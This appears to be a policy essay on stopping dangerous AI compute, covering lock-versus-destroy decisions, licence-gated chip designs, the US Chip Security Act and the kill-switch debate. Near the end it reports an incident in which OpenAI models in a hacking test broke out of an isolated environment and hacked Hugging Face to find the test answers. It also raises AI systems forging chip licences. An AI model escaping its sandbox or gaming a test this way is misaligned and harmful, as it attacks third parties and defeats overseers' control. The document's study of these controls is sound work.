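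Locking a data centre's chips first lowers the persistence of a later strike, meaning the chance that the strike will still work after the delay. Stealth matters for the lock itself, because a hidden switch that the target would find and remove after its first use is worth saving for a serious emergency. The analogy is imperfect, because Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker knows the current stakes, while officials facing a suspected AI threat may not.

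Competition also reduces the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work, in which competitors fear coming second because the first to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize. For a government trying to stop a rival, the equivalent worry is that the rival will finish while the investigation is still running, which would raise e.

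Surprise matters less at home. Police who already control a locked building can dismantle the machines at any time, so locking first does far less to weaken a later attempt to destroy them.

### When the harm is extinction

As H grows, the left side of the rule grows while the right side stays the same. If H is 1 million, destruction is better once its failure rate is 0.00065 lower than the lock's, a difference of about one failure in 1,500. If H is the extinction of humanity and E is fixed, the measure less likely to fail is always better in the model, because no plausible quasi-option value could outweigh even a small difference in the chance of survival.

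But E may not be fixed, because destruction may bring a catastrophe of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the leading countries in AI, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. Suppose that a strike has a chance r of starting a war as harmful as the AI threat itself. E then includes rH, and for very large H the lock is better whenever

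r > p(f − g).

With the example's numbers, that means any chance of war above 3%. H no longer appears in the condition, so a worse AI threat no longer strengthens the case for a strike. This reply depends on how the two disasters compare. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as extinction, because many people would survive it, should accept a chance of war of up to 30%. The reply is also weak for a data centre at home, where a strike would not start a war. But officials can guard a building at home and cut its cables, so the two failure rates may differ little.

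The chance of war also depends on what the rival would have done anyway. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. In its simplest version, each side's best policy is to sabotage the other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. If sabotage is already under way, one more act may add little to the risk of war. Bombing would add more, because destroying data centres would be what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls a dramatic escalation from current relations between the two countries.

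Tan's model gives a reason to doubt that p falls as H rises, even when a rival's project might kill everyone, including its own people. Both sides suffer the same catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first, and a larger catastrophe does not deter them. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. They study the choice before a race begins, while Tan studies a race already under way.

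Extreme stakes also make the decision very sensitive to p, which officials would know only roughly. If H is 1 million and E is back at 50, the two measures cost almost exactly the same when p is 0.1%. An official who estimates p at 0.2% should destroy the site, while one who estimates it at 0.05% should lock it. Officials probably could not gather enough evidence in a few hours to tell which estimate is better. Uncertainty about p favours locking first if they can soon learn more. It does not favour the lock by itself, because the true chance may be higher or lower than they think.

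A low p also means that most strikes would hit harmless targets. If governments struck 1,000 times on alarms with a 0.1% chance of being real, they would destroy about 999 data centres that posed no danger. On average, they would stop 0.15 more real threats than locks would. If each strike had more than a 0.015% chance of causing a war as bad as the threat, the strikes would do more harm than good.

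In the 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes two principles that conflict here. The first is that regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which supports a lock. The second is that they should take special precautions against catastrophic outcomes, which may support destruction. Sunstein also warns that sometimes every option risks irreversible harm. A nuclear exchange over a data centre would be one such harm.

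A government that wants to avoid choosing between these dangers can strengthen its lock in advance. If H is 10,000, cutting the lock's failure rate from 20% to 10% lowers the lock's cost by 200, which is two and a half times the quasi-option value. The lock's cost is then 230, compared with 260 for destruction.

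## Chips that stop working without a licence

How often a lock would fail depends on how it works. The obvious design, a remote switch that lets officials send the chips a signal to stop, fails against an owner who wants to keep them running. The owner controls everything that reaches the chips and can unplug the network cable or put the machines in a shielded room. If the chips were smuggled, officials may not even know where to send the signal. The switch would work in a data centre whose owner cooperates, but officials could stop those chips just as well by phoning the owner.

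A licence-gated chip works only while it holds a recent, cryptographically signed licence, so officials can stop it by not sending a new one. Blocking messages doesn't help the owner, because the chip stops when its licence expires. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to keep moving. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Its main drawback is that chips keep running until their current licence expires, which takes up to a day with daily licences and up to a month with monthly ones.

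### The licence cycle

The scheme relies on public-key cryptography. An authoriser, such as a regulator, holds a private key and uses it to sign messages. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a cycle with five steps:

1. The chip generates a large random number, called a nonce, and the owner passes it to the authoriser.
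2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with its private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
3. The chip uses its built-in public key to check that the signature is genuine and matches the number it sent.
4. If so, the chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation takes one unit off the allowance. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

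The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice, because a 128-bit number is extremely unlikely to repeat. The chip stores only the public key, so taking it apart would not reveal any secret key.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can carry the numbers out and the licences back on a storage device. This matters for sensitive data centres whose operators deliberately keep them off outside networks. These operators may still object. Petrie notes that any regular outflow of data raises the worry that someone could use it to smuggle out secrets.

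The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so after a power failure every chip needs a new licence before it can do any work.

### Four designs

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called this idea offline licensing in 2024, while CNAS called it an operating licence. In RAND's version, a chip without a licence runs at about 1% of its normal performance. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, memory use and power. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND suggested adapting these counters and adding logic to enforce a maximum set by the licence. This would be the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers built the counters for debugging and owners can reach them through the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

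Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the licensing design that could be ready soonest and proposed a firmware update for existing chips. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts a licence only if the licence's serial number is higher than those of all the licences the chip has used before.

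The chip has to record the last serial number somewhere the owner can't alter. One option is a set of tiny fuses that can't be restored once blown, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses that used one for each licence would need licences of about 18 days each to last five years. Owners could also save up licences and use them after officials had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

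Petrie's 2025 design builds the lock into the chip's circuits instead. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each run the licence cycle independently. Each block also does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when its allowance runs out. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie estimates that the blocks would take up about the same share of the chip's area.

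Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. This "guarantee processor" could require a licence for all work or only for certain tasks, such as very large training runs. If it required one only for certain tasks, a false alarm would do much less harm, since companies could keep serving their customers while officials investigated. The processor could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if the owner didn't install them, which would let the authorities change the rules as they learned more.

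| Design | Where the check takes place | Without a licence | Chips it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's offline licensing | Usage counters with added logic | About 1% of normal performance | Mainly new ones |
| Firmware licensing | The chip's own firmware | Chip stops | New and existing ones |
| Embedded blocks | Thousands of small circuits | Chip stops | New ones |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a sealed enclosure | Chip stops or does only permitted work | New ones, and perhaps some existing ones |

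All four aim to make it slow and expensive to unlock chips by the thousand, since an owner who unlocks one or two can do little with them. Flaws in firmware are especially serious because an owner who finds one can exploit it on every chip at almost no extra cost, while an owner who tampers with the hardware has to work chip by chip. Embedded blocks multiply that effort because the owner would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the chip itself, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to succeed only once.

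The two hardware designs have different weaknesses. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the embedded blocks have no single protective barrier around them. The guarantee processor is easier to shield, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has worked out how much it would slow the chip.

The failure rate also depends on who owns the chips. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a harder case. Such a state might have its own chip engineers, some knowledge of how the chips were made and years to work on them. It might not need to unlock them all. If it had 100,000 locked chips and unlocked a fifth, it would have 20,000, enough for a large training run.

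### What exists and how long the rest would take

Some of the necessary parts are already on the market. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites Intel's On Demand scheme, which lets the company activate features on server processors after selling them. Nvidia introduced limits on cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler than those limits because the chip would not have to recognise the type of work it was doing. Nvidia's documents suggest that the H100 has the main security features that firmware licensing needs. It rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and it won't return to an older version that lacks the lock.

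On that basis, Petrie thought in April 2024 that engineers could write a robust version in about six months and have it running on chips within a year. But two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip metering, which all these designs need in some form, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It also put enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it reviewed. Embedded blocks and guarantee processors existed only as designs at that point.

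The same paper cites a CNAS estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the controls would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

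Old chips quickly become a small share of the total. If every new chip had a lock from a certain date, and the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, unlocked chips would make up a third of the stock after one year and about 1% after four. If the stock only doubled each year, they would make up about 6% after four years. But the number of unlocked chips would fall only as they wore out or their owners scrapped them. A secret project that needed the equivalent of 20,000 H100s would have to obtain only one in every thousand of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

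A firmware update could cover old chips, but only if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests governments could compel them to, or make the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. These incentives would do little to persuade an owner that already had enough chips or whose own government opposed the update. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of guarantee processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The owners would still have to give the engineers access.

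### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

A lock can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow AI work by restricting the chip's memory system. Officials could choose among several levels, and the chip would switch between them in a single clock cycle. The full slowdown would follow within about 80,000 cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. Ma and Forzani argue that a complete shutdown suits a threat that is certain and severe, while a slowdown can be adjusted to how uncertain the threat is. It would also give investigators more time, since a system running at a fifth of its normal speed takes five times as long to do the same work.

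Researchers tested the idea in a simulation of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, and compared several ways of slowing it. Adding an eightfold delay to the chip's shared cache, a small, fast memory, cut the speed at which a language model wrote its answer by 80%, but cut the speed at which it read the user's request by only 3%. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its size cut reading speed by 80% and writing speed by 3%. Slowing both substantially would therefore take more than one restriction. Most of these restrictions had far less effect on six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, so a data centre's other customers might be able to keep working.

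Nobody has built these circuits into a chip, and the simulations covered running models but not training them. A more basic problem is that owners can compensate for slower chips by using more of them. At a fifth of their normal speed, 100,000 chips can do roughly as much work as 20,000 unrestricted ones. At 1%, as in RAND's design, they would match only 1,000. That would make a large training run impractical, but it might be enough to run many copies of a finished model.

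The other problem is how to trigger the slowdown. Ma and Forzani suggest that the chip could detect dangerous behaviour or that a trusted authority could send a signed command. Detection by the chip would depend on advances in understanding what happens inside AI models. They acknowledge that an AI system or a hostile person might try to block the command. An ordinary off signal has the same weakness. Tying the slowdown to a licence would avoid this weakness, because the chip would slow down by default when the licence lapsed.

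When the threat is serious, the benefit of slowing a chip instead of stopping it justifies only a small increase in the risk that the lock fails. In the earlier model, stopping the chips for the first period caused a loss of 10, and the threat had a 20% chance of being real. If halving the chips' speed reduced that loss to 5, the benefit would justify raising the lock's failure rate by at most 2.5 percentage points when the possible harm was 1,000, and 0.25 points when it was 10,000. A slowdown therefore makes most sense when the suspicion is weak or the possible harm is limited.

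### Disabling a chip that someone has tampered with

If someone tried to break the lock, the response could range from a reset to the chip's permanent destruction. A security block that detects interference could reset its allowance to zero, and the owner would then need only a new licence. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would erase all the secret information inside, including the key that the chip uses to prove claims about its work. It could optionally also blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it.

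Blowing the fuses counts as destruction, even though it is part of a lock. It makes the lock harder to defeat, because an owner who experiments on the chips loses some with every failed attempt. Honest owners can also lose chips if a sensor mistakes a fault or a rough delivery for an attack.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper detector separate from the guarantee processor, so that only someone with physical access to the chips could trigger it. A government could not use it remotely to destroy a rival's chips, and neither could a hacker or a rogue AI system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* favours a less drastic standard, in which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That would preserve the chips, but it would deter owners from tampering only if inspectors visited and governments acted on what they found.

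### How a lock can become permanent

A working chip that can never get another licence is as useless to its owner as a bombed one. This could happen if someone deleted every copy of the authoriser's private key, by accident or on purpose. Petrie's embedded blocks have the matching public key hardwired into their circuits, so the authoriser could not switch to a new key pair and the owners would have to replace the chips.

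Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Each extra copy makes losing the key less likely but gives thieves another target, and a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. One answer is to use several keys and require only some of them for each licence. Who should hold them is a political question. In the table below, each key has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others.

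| Signatures required | Chance that nobody can issue licences | Chance that a thief can issue them |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two signatures out of three reduces both risks by a factor of more than 30. Petrie (2024) suggested a similar rule, under which two-thirds of approved regulators must sign each licence.

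Even a small risk of losing the key can mean a large expected loss, because one key may govern many data centres. If it governs 100 sites, each with compute worth 100 as in the earlier model, a 1% chance of losing the key gives an expected loss of 100. This is more than the lock's quasi-option value of 80 at a single site. Owners would bear this risk even in years without an emergency. Using different keys for different batches of chips, which Petrie suggests as a protection against theft, would also limit the damage from losing a key.

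If communications failed, chips would keep running until their allowance ran out. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would leave time to find another way to deliver new ones, such as a satellite link or a courier. But the chips would lock whether officials had refused a licence or it had just failed to arrive. If officials disconnected a data centre as a precaution, its licence-gated chips would stop a few days later unless somebody brought in licences by hand. A blackout would be worse, because every chip would restart with an allowance of zero. If the blackout also cut communications, harmless data centres across a region would stay locked after their power came back.

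The authoriser could also disappear. A government might abolish the agency that signs licences, or an international body might collapse if its members fell out. The private key might still exist, but nobody would have the authority to use it. Backups of the key wouldn't solve this, though the rules could name a successor in advance.

Petrie and colleagues propose a technical safeguard called a baseline ruleset. When a licence lapsed, the chip would be limited to a short list of tasks that would always be allowed, such as working in small clusters or running particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. They compare this to a "bill of rights" for owners. A lost key, a broken connection or a missing authoriser would do less harm, because the chips would keep some of their value.

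However, the baseline would have to be permanent to be useful, and Petrie and colleagues point out that the authorities could not reliably correct any loopholes in it. They also warn that the dangers of an approved model may become clear only long after its release. If an approved model turned out to be the threat, the lock could not stop it. The baseline therefore makes the lock more tolerable for owners but leaves officials less able to respond to what they learn.

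A design flaw in a security block could also stop a chip whose licence is valid, and the manufacturer cannot change the circuit after making the chip. Petrie thinks ordinary testing can control this risk, since chips already contain many other components that have to work every time.

### If someone can forge the signatures

All the figures in the table assume that a thief has to steal each key separately. But anyone who could exploit a weakness in the mathematics behind the signatures could forge licences for every chip that used the same algorithm, without stealing any keys. Having 10,000 blocks on a chip would offer no protection, because the same method would work on all of them. The lock's failure rate could suddenly rise from a low figure to nearly 100%.

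Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models. The statement names no algorithms, and the companies are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

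Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a common method that is not one of the post-quantum standards. It is unclear from the statement whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms, or whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge a signature in practice. But the statement does make more concrete the danger that an AI system might forge signatures and write its own licences. A lock on AI chips is supposed to hold against very capable AI systems, and such systems are now helping to find weaknesses in cryptography.

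A lock would be hard to repair after such a discovery. Petrie hardwires the public key to prevent anyone from setting it up wrongly, by accident or on purpose, but this also commits the chip to one key and one algorithm for life. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave a general warning about this problem on 2 December, saying that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness.

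Firmware licensing is more flexible in this respect, because the manufacturer can send out an update with a new public key. But the chip checks the manufacturer's signature before accepting an update. If that signature also relies on a broken algorithm, an owner could forge an update that removes the lock.

New chips could use post-quantum signatures from the start. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the US standards agency NIST plans to move to them. The circuits might be larger than those for ECDSA, but even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 1,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

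Petrie also proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip, so that no single discovery can unlock it. Some would use post-quantum signatures, others would share a secret key with the authoriser, and a third kind would use no cryptography. This third kind would hold 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain a different selection of 50. Each licence reveals part of the secret, so the block gets weaker over time. Petrie estimates that after 100 monthly licences an owner would know half of the bits and could guess a valid licence in about a year.

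This variety makes the lock harder to break but raises the risk of locking the chip permanently. A chip with three kinds of block needs valid licences for all three, so a forger who has defeated only one kind still cannot use it. But an authoriser who loses the secrets for even one kind can no longer unlock it. If each set of secrets had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of a permanent lock would be about 3%, the same as when a licence needs all three signatures.

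## The dispute over switches in exported chips

A lock is most useful on chips that officials cannot reach in person, and many of those are abroad. Since May 2025 the US Congress has been debating what American companies should have to build into the AI chips they export. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where the chips are. It would not require any way of turning them off, but its opponents often attack it as a step towards a "kill switch".

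### From a Senate bill to the defence bill

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate on 8 May 2025 to make this harder, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. Cotton's bill would require exporters to report any chip that ended up in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that had been tampered with.

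The bill has had wide support in both parties. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. By mid-July senators had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other bills on chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December. His was the last approval the leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text.

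The latest full version available is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Huizenga drafted in June. It is milder than Cotton's bill in several ways.

| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year |
| Form of the checks | Location verification on every exported AI chip | Audits, company attestations, location signals or other methods |
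| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; compulsory if officials find them appropriate | Study within two years; officials may then require them |
| Disabling chips | Officials must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips | The Act does not direct officials to require a kill switch |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates from a similar House version that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let owners prepare for the inspectors.

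### What a location check can do

The strictest of the permitted checks relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. A reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's signing key. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes such timing methods as complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location.

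A smuggled chip would keep working even if it stopped responding to location checks, so officials would learn that something was wrong but would still need another way to stop the chip. The checks also don't identify the user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model.

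Opponents still have grounds for linking the checks to a switch. Cotton's bill ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy took this to include a kill switch, and pointed to the licensing schemes that RAND and CNAS had proposed in 2024. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who co-sponsors the Act, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). With both measures in place, officials could stop a chip from operating legally by refusing it a licence if it failed its location check.

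Huizenga's amendment leaves out the study of ways to modify chips. Under one clause, the Act doesn't order the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, and another clause preserves all the department's other powers over exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates this wording when it claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. If the final text keeps the wording, Congress will not have required a switch or ruled one out.

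### The case against a built-in switch

Nvidia was suspected of building a remote switch into its chips before anyone had required one. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors, meaning hidden ways into a system, in the H20 chip. The US government had agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China only two weeks earlier. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied there was one. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the episode doesn't prove that ordinary buyers were afraid.

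Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, explained the company's objections in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber argues that good security uses several layers so that no single flaw can bring down a system. A hardwired switch, in Reber's view, would be a single point of failure that the owner could not remove, and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States introduced in 1993. A researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The centre adds that American and allied customers buy the same AI chips as everyone else. An attacker who learned to trigger the switch could therefore disable computers in hospitals or power networks in the countries that asked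 for it.

Some of this overstates the danger. Reber lists CT scanners, self-driving cars and game consoles among the products that use Nvidia's chips, but Huizenga's amendment covers only chips for data centres. Reber also has in mind a control that works without the owner's knowledge, whereas a licensing scheme would be public. An attacker could not stop a licence-gated chip just by sending it a signal, but could break into the authoriser's systems and block new licences, which would shut down every site that depended on them within days or weeks. Licensing moves the single point of failure from the chip to the authoriser, which is easier to guard, but a failure there would affect far more machines.

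The commercial objection is harder to answer with better engineering. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Castro argues in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* that buyers would fear a unilateral American shutdown even if the switch worked perfectly. Castro points out that US officials have the same worry about Chinese-made port cranes and connected cars. According to Roll Call, a technology industry group whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI told congressional leaders in September 2026 that even the impression of deeper US government control does harm.

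Ukraine's dispute with SpaceX illustrates the fear. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says that restrictions on Starshield, the company's satellite network for governments, are hampering Ukraine's drone defences. SpaceX denies slowing the service. Customers who depend on equipment that someone else controls may suspect interference even when there is none.

### The case for controls that travel with the chip

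Supporters of the Act point first to smuggling. An export licence binds the seller and the first buyer, but has little force once a middleman resells the chips in a third country. Only a control inside the chip stays with it after resale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That would be enough for seven large training runs using 20,000 chips each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

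The fund answers the commercial objection by arguing that location checks would increase exports. If officials cannot track chips, they can prevent smuggling only by blocking sales to whole regions, which pushes those countries towards Chinese suppliers. The checks need only a software update, cannot read a customer's data and cannot slow or stop a chip. Data centres that are not connected to outside networks could use audits instead.

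This is a convincing defence of location checks, but not of a switch. The fund reassures buyers that a chip would keep running wherever it went. Because smuggled chips would keep running too, the checks would not stop a dangerous training run on them. To stop one, officials would need the kind of control that the fund says it doesn't want.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could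 Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster sponsors the bill and is recalling an unrecorded conversation, but Nvidia's later actions support the account. Around 1 December, shortly before Huang testified, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Commerce Department. Reber had accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user" as compatible with good security, and although Fleet Intelligence is still software, it is no longer optional for these customers.

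### How easy reversal may encourage more use

Quasi-option value favours a lock because officials can lift it after a false alarm. But a measure that is easy to use and undo is also tempting to use for other purposes. During a tariff dispute, a government could refuse licences to a few foreign data centres and restore them once it had won a concession. Bombing the same data centres would be a far riskier way to bargain. No published study appears to have tested whether governments use reversible powers more often than irreversible ones, so this argument is unproven.

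The history of export controls gives it some support. The US government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accuses President Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls" to China, which the White House disputes. Allies have reason to worry too. Another bill in the defence package, the MATCH Act, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US limits on chipmaking equipment. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies.

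Frequent use is not bad in itself. In the earlier model, officials could justify a lock on much weaker evidence than a strike, so many of the extra uses would do more good than harm. The problem is that when a government uses the switch abroad, most of the harm falls on the chips' owner and, later, on exporters who lose customers, rather than on that government.

The same model shows roughly how much misuse would cancel the lock's benefit. When the possible harm is 1,000, the loss in each emergency is 100 smaller with the lock than with destruction, and each stoppage causes a loss of 10. Ten stoppages for trade reasons would cancel the saving from one emergency. If each also caused a loss of 40 in trust, two would be enough.

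Misuse could also make the lock less effective, because buyers would look for chips without one. Suppose a government can rely on either the lock or destruction, but not both, and destruction works equally well on all chips. If the possible harm is 1,000, the lock is the better choice until about 62% of real threats run on chips without a lock. If the harm is 3,000, that limit falls to about 8%.

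One reply is that the United States can already put pressure on other countries by refusing to sell them new chips. If a country's stock of chips would otherwise have tripled in a year, a one-year ban leaves it with a third of the compute it would have had. A switch would add a good deal of leverage because it would also threaten the remaining third and would take effect in days.

A more promising reply is that shared control and published rules could prevent most misuse. If several governments had to agree before anyone could refuse a licence, none of them could use the switch alone in a trade dispute. Because the chips stop when a licence lapses, this works only if no single government can block renewal by refusing to sign. Shared control would also do little to protect a country in dispute with the whole group. Published rules could limit refusals to emergencies and require the government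 to compensate owners after a false alarm.

The amendment's existing safeguards would not do this. They include public consultation, unclassified reports to Congress and 30 days' notice before officials waive the requirements, but these govern how officials set or relax the rules for chips. The amendment also adopts a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block some export licences, which guards against selling too much. None of these provisions would help a foreign owner whose chips had stopped for political reasons.

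Published rules are a weak protection if the government that holds the switch can change them alone. Shared control is stronger, but reaching agreement takes time. If the possible harm is 10,000, each percentage point that the delay adds to the lock's failure rate adds 20 to the expected harm, as much as two wrongful stoppages. If the possible harm is 1,000, each point adds only 2, and sharing control is worthwhile even if it prevents only one wrongful stoppage for every five emergencies.

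## Shutdown orders, power cuts and network shutdowns

Licence-gated chips are not yet on sale, so a government that wanted to stop an AI system today would have to order people to switch something off. Officials would first need to know which system was responsible, where it was running and who could stop it. When an AI system broke into a company's servers in July 2026, ten days passed before the public learned whose system it was.

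### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In each of the 898 problems in the test, ExploitGym, a model receives a known software flaw and has to write code that exploits it. OpenAI ran the models in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a server for installing software packages, and switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to reach the internet and searched for the test's answers. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its database.

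The break-in began on 11 July and Hugging Face shut the models out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI identified the models as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

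A government trying to stop the attack in progress could easily have hit the wrong target. The models had taken over another company's public service for running code and launched the rest of the attack from there. They also used a stolen account on a separate service as a relay. Cutting the power at the apparent source would have harmed an innocent company and at most interrupted the attack, because the models were probably still running on OpenAI's compute.

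The measures that worked were narrow. Hugging Face closed the two routes the models had used, replaced its stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. This in effect locked the model rather than the chips, and whoever holds the encryption key can restore the prototype.

If a government shut down every advanced model as a precaution, investigators might also lose the tools they need to find out whether it is safe to lift the shutdown. In this investigation, Hugging Face's staff first asked Anthropic's Claude models to analyse the attack logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack code. The staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

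### The AI Kill Switch Act

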